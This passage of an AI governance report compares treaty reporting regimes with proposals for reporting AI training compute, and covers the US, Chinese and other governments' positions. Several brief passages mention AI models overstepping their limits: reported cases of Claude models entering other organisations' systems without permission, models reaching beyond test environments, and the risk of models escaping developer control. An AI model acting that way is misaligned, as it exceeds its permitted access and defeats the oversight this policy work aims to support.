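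A plant must declare its planned activities at least 60 days before the year begins. If it later plans additional activity involving a Schedule 2 chemical, its government must declare that activity at least five days before it starts. States have thus already accepted advance notice of private companies' plans, the part of a compute report that companies might resist most.

The treaty also protects business secrets much as the two-version report for Larkfield AI does. The international inspectorate receives the plant's capacity, the amounts it made and what they were for. Other states can ask for the plant's name, owner, address and main activities and the names of its chemicals, but not for quantities or capacity. The Larkfield form instead hides the address and gives a rough quantity.

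Inspections have limits too. A Schedule 2 plant gets at most two routine visits a year, with at least 48 hours' notice, and each visit normally lasts no more than 96 hours. A written agreement for each site usually sets out how inspectors will work there. If inspectors want to see areas beyond the declared plant, the host can protect sensitive equipment under rules called managed access.

States accepted all this partly because they wanted their rivals to give up chemical weapons, and partly because staying out would restrict their trade. Starting three years after the treaty took effect, members could trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other members. The limits on inspections also made the rules easier for industry to accept, and the same limits applied to every member.

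On 30 December 1999, more than two and a half years after the treaty took effect, the United States published a rule applying it to private companies (Federal Register, 1999). A compute threshold could be badly out of date after a similar delay.

### Nuclear material: a number that has lasted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes the figures from the agency's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980: 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, with the boundary at 20% enrichment. The agency still uses both figures.

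A significant quantity is the amount of missing material that inspectors need to be able to notice, and a separate "detection time" sets how quickly they need to notice it. It is not a reporting threshold, and most states in the system have to account for much smaller amounts.

This distinction between what must be reported and what checks are designed to detect would be useful for AI. Governments could require reports from 10^25 FLOP but design their checks to find a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP within, say, three months. They would then promise each other only what the checks can plausibly achieve.

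The significant quantity has lasted because the physics of uranium doesn't change, but critics have challenged it with an argument similar to the one about algorithmic progress. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, which would lower the 25 kg figure for uranium to about 3 kg. A skilled designer can make a weapon from less material, much as a skilled developer can train a model with less compute. The uranium dispute is over a factor of eight across more than four decades, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate for AI implies a factor of six every year.

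Many countries have almost no nuclear material to inspect. According to the IAEA, more than 100 have signed small quantities protocols, which suspend many of the usual procedures while a state remains eligible. This sensibly widens membership without wasting inspectors' time, but the early version suspended too much. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency could draw conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 all had protocols based on the original text. A country with no frontier AI developer could likewise submit a one-line declaration each year, but the regime should keep the right to ask whether it is still accurate.

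The system's worst failure was in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, even though the agency had been inspecting its declared material for years. Inspectors had checked whether that material was all there, and it largely was, but nobody had a good way to find what Iraq had left out. Undeclared training runs pose the same problem.

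The agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states report a much wider range of information. The version for European states without nuclear weapons, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and others, requires them to report exports of listed equipment, including the quantity and where the buyer intended to use it. Slovenia's protocol, in the text published by the legal database Tax-Fin-Lex, also requires a report on imports of more than 10 tonnes of uranium a year. Smaller shipments count toward that total, so an importer can't avoid reporting by splitting an order.

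Much of this extra information can be fairly rough, as states may estimate some quantities and need not give detailed accounts of some items. This approach suits AI well, since a government could ask for exact figures on a few models and rough ones on chip imports, research spending and the largest data centres. Together, these figures would make a hidden programme harder to explain.

The nuclear system is a much weaker precedent for government acceptance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted full safeguards, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, only volunteer certain civilian facilities for inspection. The United States and China would be the main countries reporting under a shared AI regime.

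Belfield finds the nuclear analogy appealing because the AI supply chain is so concentrated. Each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Access to chips could therefore be a reward for countries that join an agreement. But Belfield says the case would be much weaker if training methods improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many sites. Training methods already seem to be improving significantly.

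### Computers: a number that kept moving

Export controls on fast computers are the closest parallel to a compute threshold, because officials also had to set a threshold based on operations. They used speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), rather than total operations. Officials wanted to keep powerful machines away from foreign weapons programmes.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the American thresholds. In 1992, any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence, and in 1994 the limit rose to 1,500. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in the third of four country groups, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

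| When | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| August 1999 | 12,300 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in about six years, and officials still struggled to keep up. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that the government had used to define a high-performance computer twelve years earlier. A new Intel chip reportedly prompted the final rise in the table, because a popular server with 32 of the chips reached exactly 190,000 MTOPS.

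Frequent revision was at least possible. In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review its policy every six months, and the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) repeated the commitment. The Arms Control Association reported that the White House was already predicting the next increase when it announced the July changes. Companies could plan around this because the threshold was openly temporary.

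A bigger problem was that the limit applied to each machine. Buyers could link ordinary machines into a cluster, so the limit did little to restrict the total computing power they could assemble. A congressional committee found in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this. A limit on each training run has a similar problem, because developers can distil a large model into a small one, or train several models and merge them.

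As early as 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS had become a poor benchmark and recommended basing the thresholds on militarily important uses. The government kept the unit for another decade, largely because Congress wrote it into a defence law for 1998. Under that law, the president could raise one of the levels only by sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the law required him to keep them. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal.

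The United States finally replaced its measure of computer performance in 2006. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons: the old measure was hard to calculate, ranked computers badly and was outdated because ordinary machines could be combined into clusters. The new measure counted only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more. That suited scientific computing in 2006, but most AI training now uses 16 bits or fewer, so a compute threshold in that unit would miss nearly all of it.

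This is strong evidence against writing a unit of measurement into a statute, but weaker evidence against compute thresholds in general. An outdated reporting threshold does less harm than an outdated export limit, which blocks a legitimate sale or lets through a machine that helps a weapons programme. However, the export limits only ever needed to be raised, while there is pressure both to raise and to lower a compute threshold.

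Outdated thresholds also wasted inspectors' time. American officials had to check that exported computers were where the buyers said they were, and by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 checks, some for machines that no longer needed controlling.

Governments were able to agree on the number mainly because they gave up so little. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom, in which one member could block another's exports. It ended in 1994 because members no longer agreed on which countries to target. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is voluntary. Members agree on a list of sensitive goods, tell each other about certain sales and report refused licences within 60 days, but each government makes its own decisions and may sell what another member has just refused to sell.

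Governments still had to update national law after each change. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2002 to raise the computer threshold, and the United States applied the increase a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Members agreed to another increase in December 2009, but Congress did not receive the president's required report until February 2011, according to a rule summary reproduced by Visual Compliance.

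The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales of supercomputers. In 1993 the United States unilaterally raised the limit to 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). Japan protested and raised its limit only to 1,500. If two allies with almost the whole market between them couldn't keep to one limit, rivals will need a procedure for changing it that both have accepted in advance.

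### Biology: reports that few people read

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Talks on a binding protocol to strengthen it stopped in 2001. To reduce suspicion, members exchange yearly reports, as agreed in 1986, on subjects such as high-security laboratories, biological defence research, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories. The head of the treaty's support unit told a meeting in August 2025 that these reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025).

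Participation in reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is poor but improving. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) counts 108 reports from 189 members (57%) by 12 September 2025. Only 67 had arrived by the April deadline, but the total was likely to pass the previous year's record of 113. Over the past six years, 63 members had reported every time, while 35 had never reported, down from 62 in 2020.

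Few governments seem to read the reports. At a 2024 workshop, the support unit polled about 60 of the officials responsible for them. Only 7%, or about four people, said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 29% said they never did. Around 65% of the reports for 2025 were closed to the public, so outside experts couldn't read those. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) lists the lack of analysis, the restricted access and doubts about accuracy among the reasons the reports have been of limited use. One reason for doubt is that the Soviet Union had a huge secret weapons programme when the exchange began, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

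Some governments that wanted to report struggled to do so. Officials told the support unit that they often had no legal power to demand information from other bodies in their own country. A shared AI regime should therefore start with national laws that require companies to answer, so that governments can get the information they promise to report.

States accepted the exchange because it demands little of them. They face no penalty for failing to report, nobody checks what they submit, and they can keep their reports from the public. Making the exchange more demanding has proved very hard. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report on the negotiations, describes a dilemma that would also apply to AI: simpler forms might attract more reports but make them less informative, and longer ones might do the opposite.

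The members' working group on strengthening the treaty decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. CBW Events also reported that in December 2025, Russian procedural objections ended the members' annual meeting on the day it opened. The report forms have not changed since 2011. An AI reporting form that stayed the same for 15 years would be useless, so governments shouldn't need unanimity to change it.

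### What carries over to training compute

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best template for the structure of a regime. Governments could require a short report on every covered model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and a closer outside audit of any trained with more than 10^26. They should also audit each company's most capable model, regardless of its training compute. Negotiators could set a lower limit for BZ because they knew how dangerous it was, but nobody knows how dangerous a new AI model is until it exists.

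A rule like the one that adds up small uranium shipments over a year would also help with customers who split a training run between several cloud companies, provided those companies all report to the same authority.

Training compute is harder to measure than the materials covered by older agreements. An inspector who arrives a year after a government declares its uranium can weigh it again, and a factory that has handled a banned chemical may still have traces of it. A developer uses training compute once, leaving a model that anyone with access can copy, and an inspector can't determine from the finished model how many operations went into it. The closest equivalent to a stockpile is the supply of chips, but as the previous section showed, even a small error in accounting for them could hide a training run.

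Private ownership of AI developers is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because the chemical treaty reaches private plants through national law and its secrecy rules have made that workable. But there are far more chemical plants than frontier AI developers, so it is harder to infer one plant's activity from a national total than one developer's. If a national total for training compute covered only two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Governments should publish or exchange totals only when they cover several companies of similar size, and use broad ranges otherwise.

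The reason for reporting is the hardest part of these agreements to copy. The chemical, nuclear and biological reports all support a promise not to make weapons, and an honest report helps to show that a state is keeping that promise. If a factory declares five tonnes of a chemical for making ink, neighbouring states have a little less reason to worry. A compute reporting regime has no such promise behind it, so a rival government may be more worried after reading a truthful report that a company has just trained the most capable model in the world.

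## What governments and companies stand to gain or lose

A truthful compute report can alarm a rival as easily as reassure it, so each government would need its own reason to join a reporting regime. Companies would need one too, since they hold the information and have a lot of influence over American law. Most parties would lose little by joining, but the United States and China would lose the most, and neither has promised the other anything like a compute report.

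### The White House prefers promises to laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI.

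*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

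The companies have therefore agreed to collect much of what a government would want to know, but to report it only to their own boards. Sending some of it to a government office would take little extra work. The companies would mainly lose the ability to decide what officials learn.

The accord creates no legal duties, although its text allows for the measures to become law one day. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

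In October, the White House and some of the leading companies released a second voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026) assessed it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Londono sees it as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

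Any such document binds only the companies that sign it, and only for as long as they choose. That may be enough for a president who trusts the signatories, but China has no reason to rely on a promise that American companies made to their own president.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks favours product liability over an approval regime, and points out that the EU's own strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability gives companies a good reason to be careful, but courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and liability doesn't give officials notice of a model months before its release. A reporting rule also doesn't require the approval that Sacks objects to.

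Sacks has little enthusiasm for new rules of any kind. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him as saying of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." But in a post of 17 October, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies". A narrow reporting rule would meet that condition.

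Congress could soon be more willing to act. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI safety bill. Under Republican control, legislation has largely stalled, as Warner's blocked bill and the unfinished FRONTIER Act show. Democrats will still need 60 votes to get most bills through the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, so a modest bill has a better chance. A rule that required a dozen companies to file reports, and gave nobody the power to block a model, is one of the few AI measures that might pass.

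For the United States, the main drawback of sharing reports abroad would be revealing to China roughly how far ahead American companies are. Using broad ranges and setting late reporting dates would limit how much is revealed. Washington might accept the remaining disclosure if there were a realistic prospect of Chinese companies filing reports too, which depends heavily on the threshold.

### Anthropic's draft bill

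The threshold was already central to a dispute in Washington. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a tenth of the figure in California's law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's other terms.

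The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend the model.

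Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

#### Sacks: the line is too low

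Sacks argued in October that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He returned to the point on 30 November, saying that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Small firms would have to pay for safeguards meant for much stronger systems, a cost that big laboratories could absorb more easily.

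Anthropic's disclosure about its own training compute came four days later. The table compares Sacks's figure with it and with outside estimates.

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next big model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI's estimate) | 9.4 × 10^26 | 94 |
| Grok-3 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | Below 10^26 | Less than 10 |
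| Claude Opus 4 series (Nesov's revised guess) | 7.3 × 10^25 | 7 |

Sacks is about right for the largest models. He may become more accurate if Nesov guessed correctly, in a comment on backslashN's post, about a pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. But he is wrong by a factor of at least ten for most of the Claude models released in 2026, though he spoke before Anthropic published its figure.

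His point about start-ups is stronger. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded young company can already afford, and the price is falling. It is fair to say that a fixed threshold at that level would eventually cover start-ups, though how bad this would be depends on other factors.

The burden on start-ups depends on whether the law also has a test of company size and on what it requires of the companies it covers. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which would exclude most start-ups if the bill defined "large" sensibly. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimates implied up to 333 hours of paperwork a year for each company. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost up to about $67,000, or half a percent of the cost of a $14 million training run. Hiring outside evaluators would cost far more.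 Sacks's argument is therefore fairly strong against applying Anthropic's whole bill to a start-up, but weak against asking it only for a report.

#### Safety advocates: the bill is too weak

The angrier criticism came from people who usually agree with Anthropic. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, judged the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act because the draft had no standards or licences for evaluators and made it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that without licences, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Gold (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic, long seen as the company promoting safety, was now on the defensive.

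Anthropic first defended the draft. A spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, gave a fuller reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

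Cimino said the text put existing Anthropic proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He promised new wording on state law. He wrote that Congress should override states only with a very strong federal standard, and that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking in an emergency but also to guard against abuse of that power. He said the $1 billion and 50-person figures came from California law and conceded that it was probably time to revisit them.

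Cimino compared the court process with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, where a government can weigh harms against benefits. Mowshowitz thought this comparison overlooked that losing control of a powerful AI system could be permanent. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue about it in court afterwards.

Anthropic shifted its position somewhat on 29 October, when it told Governor Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block a seriously risky model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). This is hard to reconcile with the leaked draft, which would have reserved that power for the Commerce Department.

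Most of this dispute was about who may stop a model, who checks it and which state laws remain in force. A rule that only requires reporting would avoid nearly all of that. Sacks's complaint about which companies are covered would still apply, and the dispute over state law might too, if the rule's sponsors tried to override California's rules in exchange for industry support.

#### Amodei's five principles

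On 30 November, Amodei published a broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It lists five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without human control), and pacing the frontier in general. Amodei says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

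These elements all go beyond reporting, but the government would need reports to carry out most of them. For example, it can't enforce a speed limit if it doesn't know what companies are training. Many people will judge any reporting bill by its connection to these proposals. Terry (2026) wrote in "Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI", an article in the conservative National Review, that the proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

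### What the companies would give up

The main drawback of reporting for the leading American companies is that competitors could learn from a leaked report. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that even a willing company values secrecy highly.

Companies also differ in how much they lose by reporting their compute. A company that wins by outspending its competitors gives away little, but one that believes it trains more efficiently, as Anthropic does, reveals the size of its advantage. Anthropic therefore deserves some credit for publishing even a rough figure.

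Nvidia signed the accord too, but it doesn't compete mainly on models, so compute reports would do it little harm. It would have more reason to resist a register of chip sales, or meters inside its chips, if customers might then prefer a supplier without them. A regime that starts with developers' reports and cloud bills would avoid that dispute for a while.

Honest companies could also gain from a legal duty to report, because they would know that their competitors had filed the same form. Amodei argues that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a safety practice, recruits start choosing that company because of it, and competitors copy the practice to win them back. This may work for companies that worry about their reputation with researchers. A legal duty would also apply to companies that don't.

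Incidents give companies another reason to accept mandatory reporting. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments. At the moment, the company that discloses the most looks the worst. If every company had to report, disclosures would reveal less about which one had the most accidents and more about what went wrong.

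### China

China set out its general position on international AI governance in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi announced in October 2023. The initiative states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions to disrupt the supply chain. It supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and discussions within the United Nations on an international body. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai.

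These positions don't rule out a compute threshold. China objects to American chip export controls and to groups it didn't help found. It has also accepted some narrow statements on AI safety. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023, and in November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The most relevant step came during Xi's state visit in September 2026, when the White House moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in his essay. A hotline is useful once something has gone wrong, but each side needs someone to answer it, and that person would need the company contacts that a reporting regime provides. Officials who receive a call about a runaway model will want to know who trained it and how capable it is.

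But a hotline can exist for a long time without leading to anything more. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 and took until 1988 to agree on advance notice of all their strategic missile launches.

#### Which Chinese laboratories would have to report

Public estimates put no Chinese model above 10^26 FLOP, so only a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would clearly cover Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Huawei.

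Some of China's best-known models would escape even that. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used about 3.0 × 10^24 by the same formula. Both were among the strongest open-weight models of their time. These companies have probably trained larger models since, but an American negotiator would not want to rely on that assumption.

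A spending test catches more Chinese companies. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, so it almost certainly spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei probably do too. DeepSeek is harder to judge, because a hedge fund owns it and publishes little about what it spends.

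A high compute threshold would suit China well in the short run, because only American companies would have to report. But China would probably have to accept a lower threshold, or a spending test, to get the United States to agree.

#### Why China might refuse anyway

American officials chose the 10^26 threshold for an American order, and American researchers supply most of the estimates used to discuss it. That alone would make a Chinese negotiator suspicious, but the problem is fairly easy to fix if both sides agree on the number and on how to change it.

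Export controls are a harder problem. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company that declared a training run on 30,000 H100s would be admitting that it has chips it isn't supposed to have. Even a compute figure alone would help American officials judge how well the controls are working and how good Huawei's chips have become. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and a Chinese official could reasonably think he is asking China to help tighten them.

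Governments could reduce this worry by leaving the type and source of the chips out of the version that other states see. They could also promise not to use the reports to enforce export controls, but China would be right to doubt that promise, because officials would still know the figures they had read. Reporting compute in broad ranges would be a better protection.

China would gain earlier news of American models, including internal ones, and recognition as an equal in writing the rules. The recognition might matter more, because China's stated complaint is about exclusion. A regime that the United States and China designed together would resolve that complaint for China, but almost all other countries would still be excluded.

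### Europe, Britain, South Korea and India

The EU would give up the least. Its law already requires notices at 10^25 FLOP, and the French company Mistral is the only European developer on Epoch AI's list. The EU might have to accept a common reporting form that is weaker than its own, but it could keep its own rules for its own market.

In return, the EU would learn about models that it now struggles to reach. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so an American laboratory can largely avoid them by keeping its strongest model for its own staff. A shared regime would also ease political tension. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies, and the EU could defend its rules more easily if Washington collected much the same information.

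Britain's governing party, Labour, has already endorsed the basic idea. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government has been slow to turn that into law, and it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Britain has an unusually good AI Security Institute, which would benefit from advance notice of when models will be ready for testing. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent, so Britain would want its own copy of the company's reports and would be unhappy if they went only to Washington.

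South Korea hosted the 2024 Seoul summit, and its law already uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. No Korean company appears on Epoch AI's list, so the threshold seems to apply mostly to foreign companies. A regulator outside the United States with few staff and modest fines is not in a strong position to question OpenAI. South Korea would probably get more from a summary checked by the American authority than from seeking information from OpenAI directly.

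India has so far relied mainly on existing laws to govern AI. Its main interests are access to AI and the chance to build its own, and it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India has long been wary of rules that favour the countries already in the lead. It never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as discriminatory because the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while every other member gave up the option.

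A high reporting threshold reverses that bargain, because only the leaders take on duties. India might therefore accept the rule but object to having no part in writing it. It would also ask what happens when an Indian company reaches the threshold, and whether the founding members might have turned the reporting rule into a restriction by then.

### Countries with no frontier developer

By mid-2025, the developers on Epoch AI's list all came from the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. The other 189 members of the United Nations had none. A rule that covered only a few companies would put no duties on those 189 countries, but it would leave them out of decisions about models that their citizens use and that could attack their hospitals or power grids.

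The need for speed justifies keeping the group that revises the threshold small, but not withholding information from everyone else. The usual argument for a small group is that a large one can't act, and the slow biological weapons talks support this.

Governments also risk losing access to foreign models. Mowshowitz writes that the American government has already in effect blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 once, and that the improvised way it did so permanently damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. A country that runs public services on a foreign model has good reason to want warning before that happens again. A reporting regime could help other governments learn earlier that officials were worried about a model, though it couldn't guarantee access.

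Some of these countries also have more leverage than one would expect from the list. The United Arab Emirates hosts very large data centres, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. If a company trains a model in the Gulf, checking the declared site requires the host government's help. Poorer countries without chips or data centres can mainly offer legitimacy. China values this in its appeals to the United Nations, but it matters less to the Trump administration.

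A fair offer would include a public yearly summary, prompt notice of any incident that affects a country's systems, and a few rotating seats on the expert body that sets the threshold. Holders of those seats could ask why the threshold had or hadn't changed without seeing confidential company figures. The summary could be discussed publicly at the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance, both created in August 2025.

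### The case that reporting is too little

Suppose a company accurately reports that it has trained a model that could escape its control, and that staff will start using the model in two weeks. Under a pure reporting rule, the official who reads the report can only ask questions. If using the model proves to be a mistake that nobody can undo, the government will be no better off for having known about it in advance.

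A reporting law may also let legislators say they have dealt with AI and move on. It might prevent stronger laws if it overrides what states have passed. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic's draft could set a low starting point for negotiations.

The first argument shows that governments need powers beyond reporting, but reporting could still add to those powers. If Mowshowitz is right about Fable 5, Washington can already stop a model when it wants to, but does it badly. Mowshowitz also warns that under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. Reports would give officials a second source, and the company would be legally liable for lying in them.

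The political argument is harder to answer. The best protection is to write the reporting law so that it doesn't override state law, though it would then lose some industry support. If the only reporting bill that could pass also overrode California's rules on incidents and safety frameworks, safety advocates would probably be right to oppose it.

### The case that reporting is a first step to control

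A company or government that fears reporting will lead to control can point to a recent example. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, a law about publishing safety plans and reporting accidents. By June 2026 it wanted the threshold ten times lower, by October it had drafted a power to block models, and in November Amodei called for speed limits. There were reasons for each change, but anyone who had accepted the first law as final would feel misled.

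California's SB 27 would cap research computing from 1 April 2027, as Lifland and colleagues explain. A sensible reporting rule would use almost the same figures to decide which companies it covers, so a company that registered under it would also be identifying itself as a candidate for the cap.

The main reply is that governments can impose limits without requiring reports first. SB 27's sponsors proposed their cap in a state where no company has to report its training compute. Reporting can also exist without leading to limits. Biden's reporting order lasted less than fifteen months and never led to a licence or a cap. Both outcomes depended on how worried politicians were, and reports can reduce that worry as well as increase it.

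That reply is good but incomplete, because a register makes a cap quicker to enforce. Legislators could offer some protection by putting the reporting duty in a separate law that gives no power to reject a filing and expires unless renewed by a new vote, though they couldn't bind a future legislature. A foreign government is better protected than a company because it can stop sending reports if the regime starts to become something it didn't agree to.

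Without reporting, companies also risk having legislators write rules with very little information. SB 27's exemption for smaller models, which some of its supporters want to remove or revise, is an example. Legislators with a year of confidential compute figures might still have written a cap, but they would have had a better idea of where to set it.

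## Bringing the rules of different jurisdictions into line

Legislators have so far written compute rules one jurisdiction at a time. A company that sells its models worldwide has to work out several sets of duties, and each government sees only what its own law requires. Regulators could fix some of these problems by agreeing on technical details, but others would need new laws or a treaty.

### Five degrees of alignment

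At a minimum, governments could count training compute in the same way. A model trained on a lot of synthetic data can be above 10^26 FLOP under the European Commission's guidelines and below it on a narrow reading of California's law. California's Department of Technology could recommend the Commission's method in its first annual review, without negotiating with anybody. A shared method would let governments compare the figures they already receive, though it wouldn't produce new reports.

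A shared form goes a little further. Belfield expects companies to want one, because otherwise they may have to give a dozen authorities slightly different versions of the same information. The authorities would have to agree on the questions, the units and how to mark an answer as withheld. They could do this in a memorandum and keep their different thresholds. Companies would still have to file the form in several places, and each regulator could insist only on the answers its own law entitles it to.

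Under mutual recognition, a report filed in one jurisdiction satisfies the duty in another. Countries already do something similar with product testing, where national accreditation bodies sign arrangements to accept each other's work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses membership of such an arrangement as one measure of a country's capacity for cross-border AI regulation. It also uses signed agreements between regulators, joint investigations since 2024 and rulings on foreign AI providers.

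A compute report is harder to accept on trust than a test certificate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. If South Korea recognised a European filing, its ministry would be trusting the Commission, which would be trusting the company. Legislatures would also have to decide which authority punishes a false report, and require companies to file in their home jurisdiction, or some would choose the most lenient regulator.

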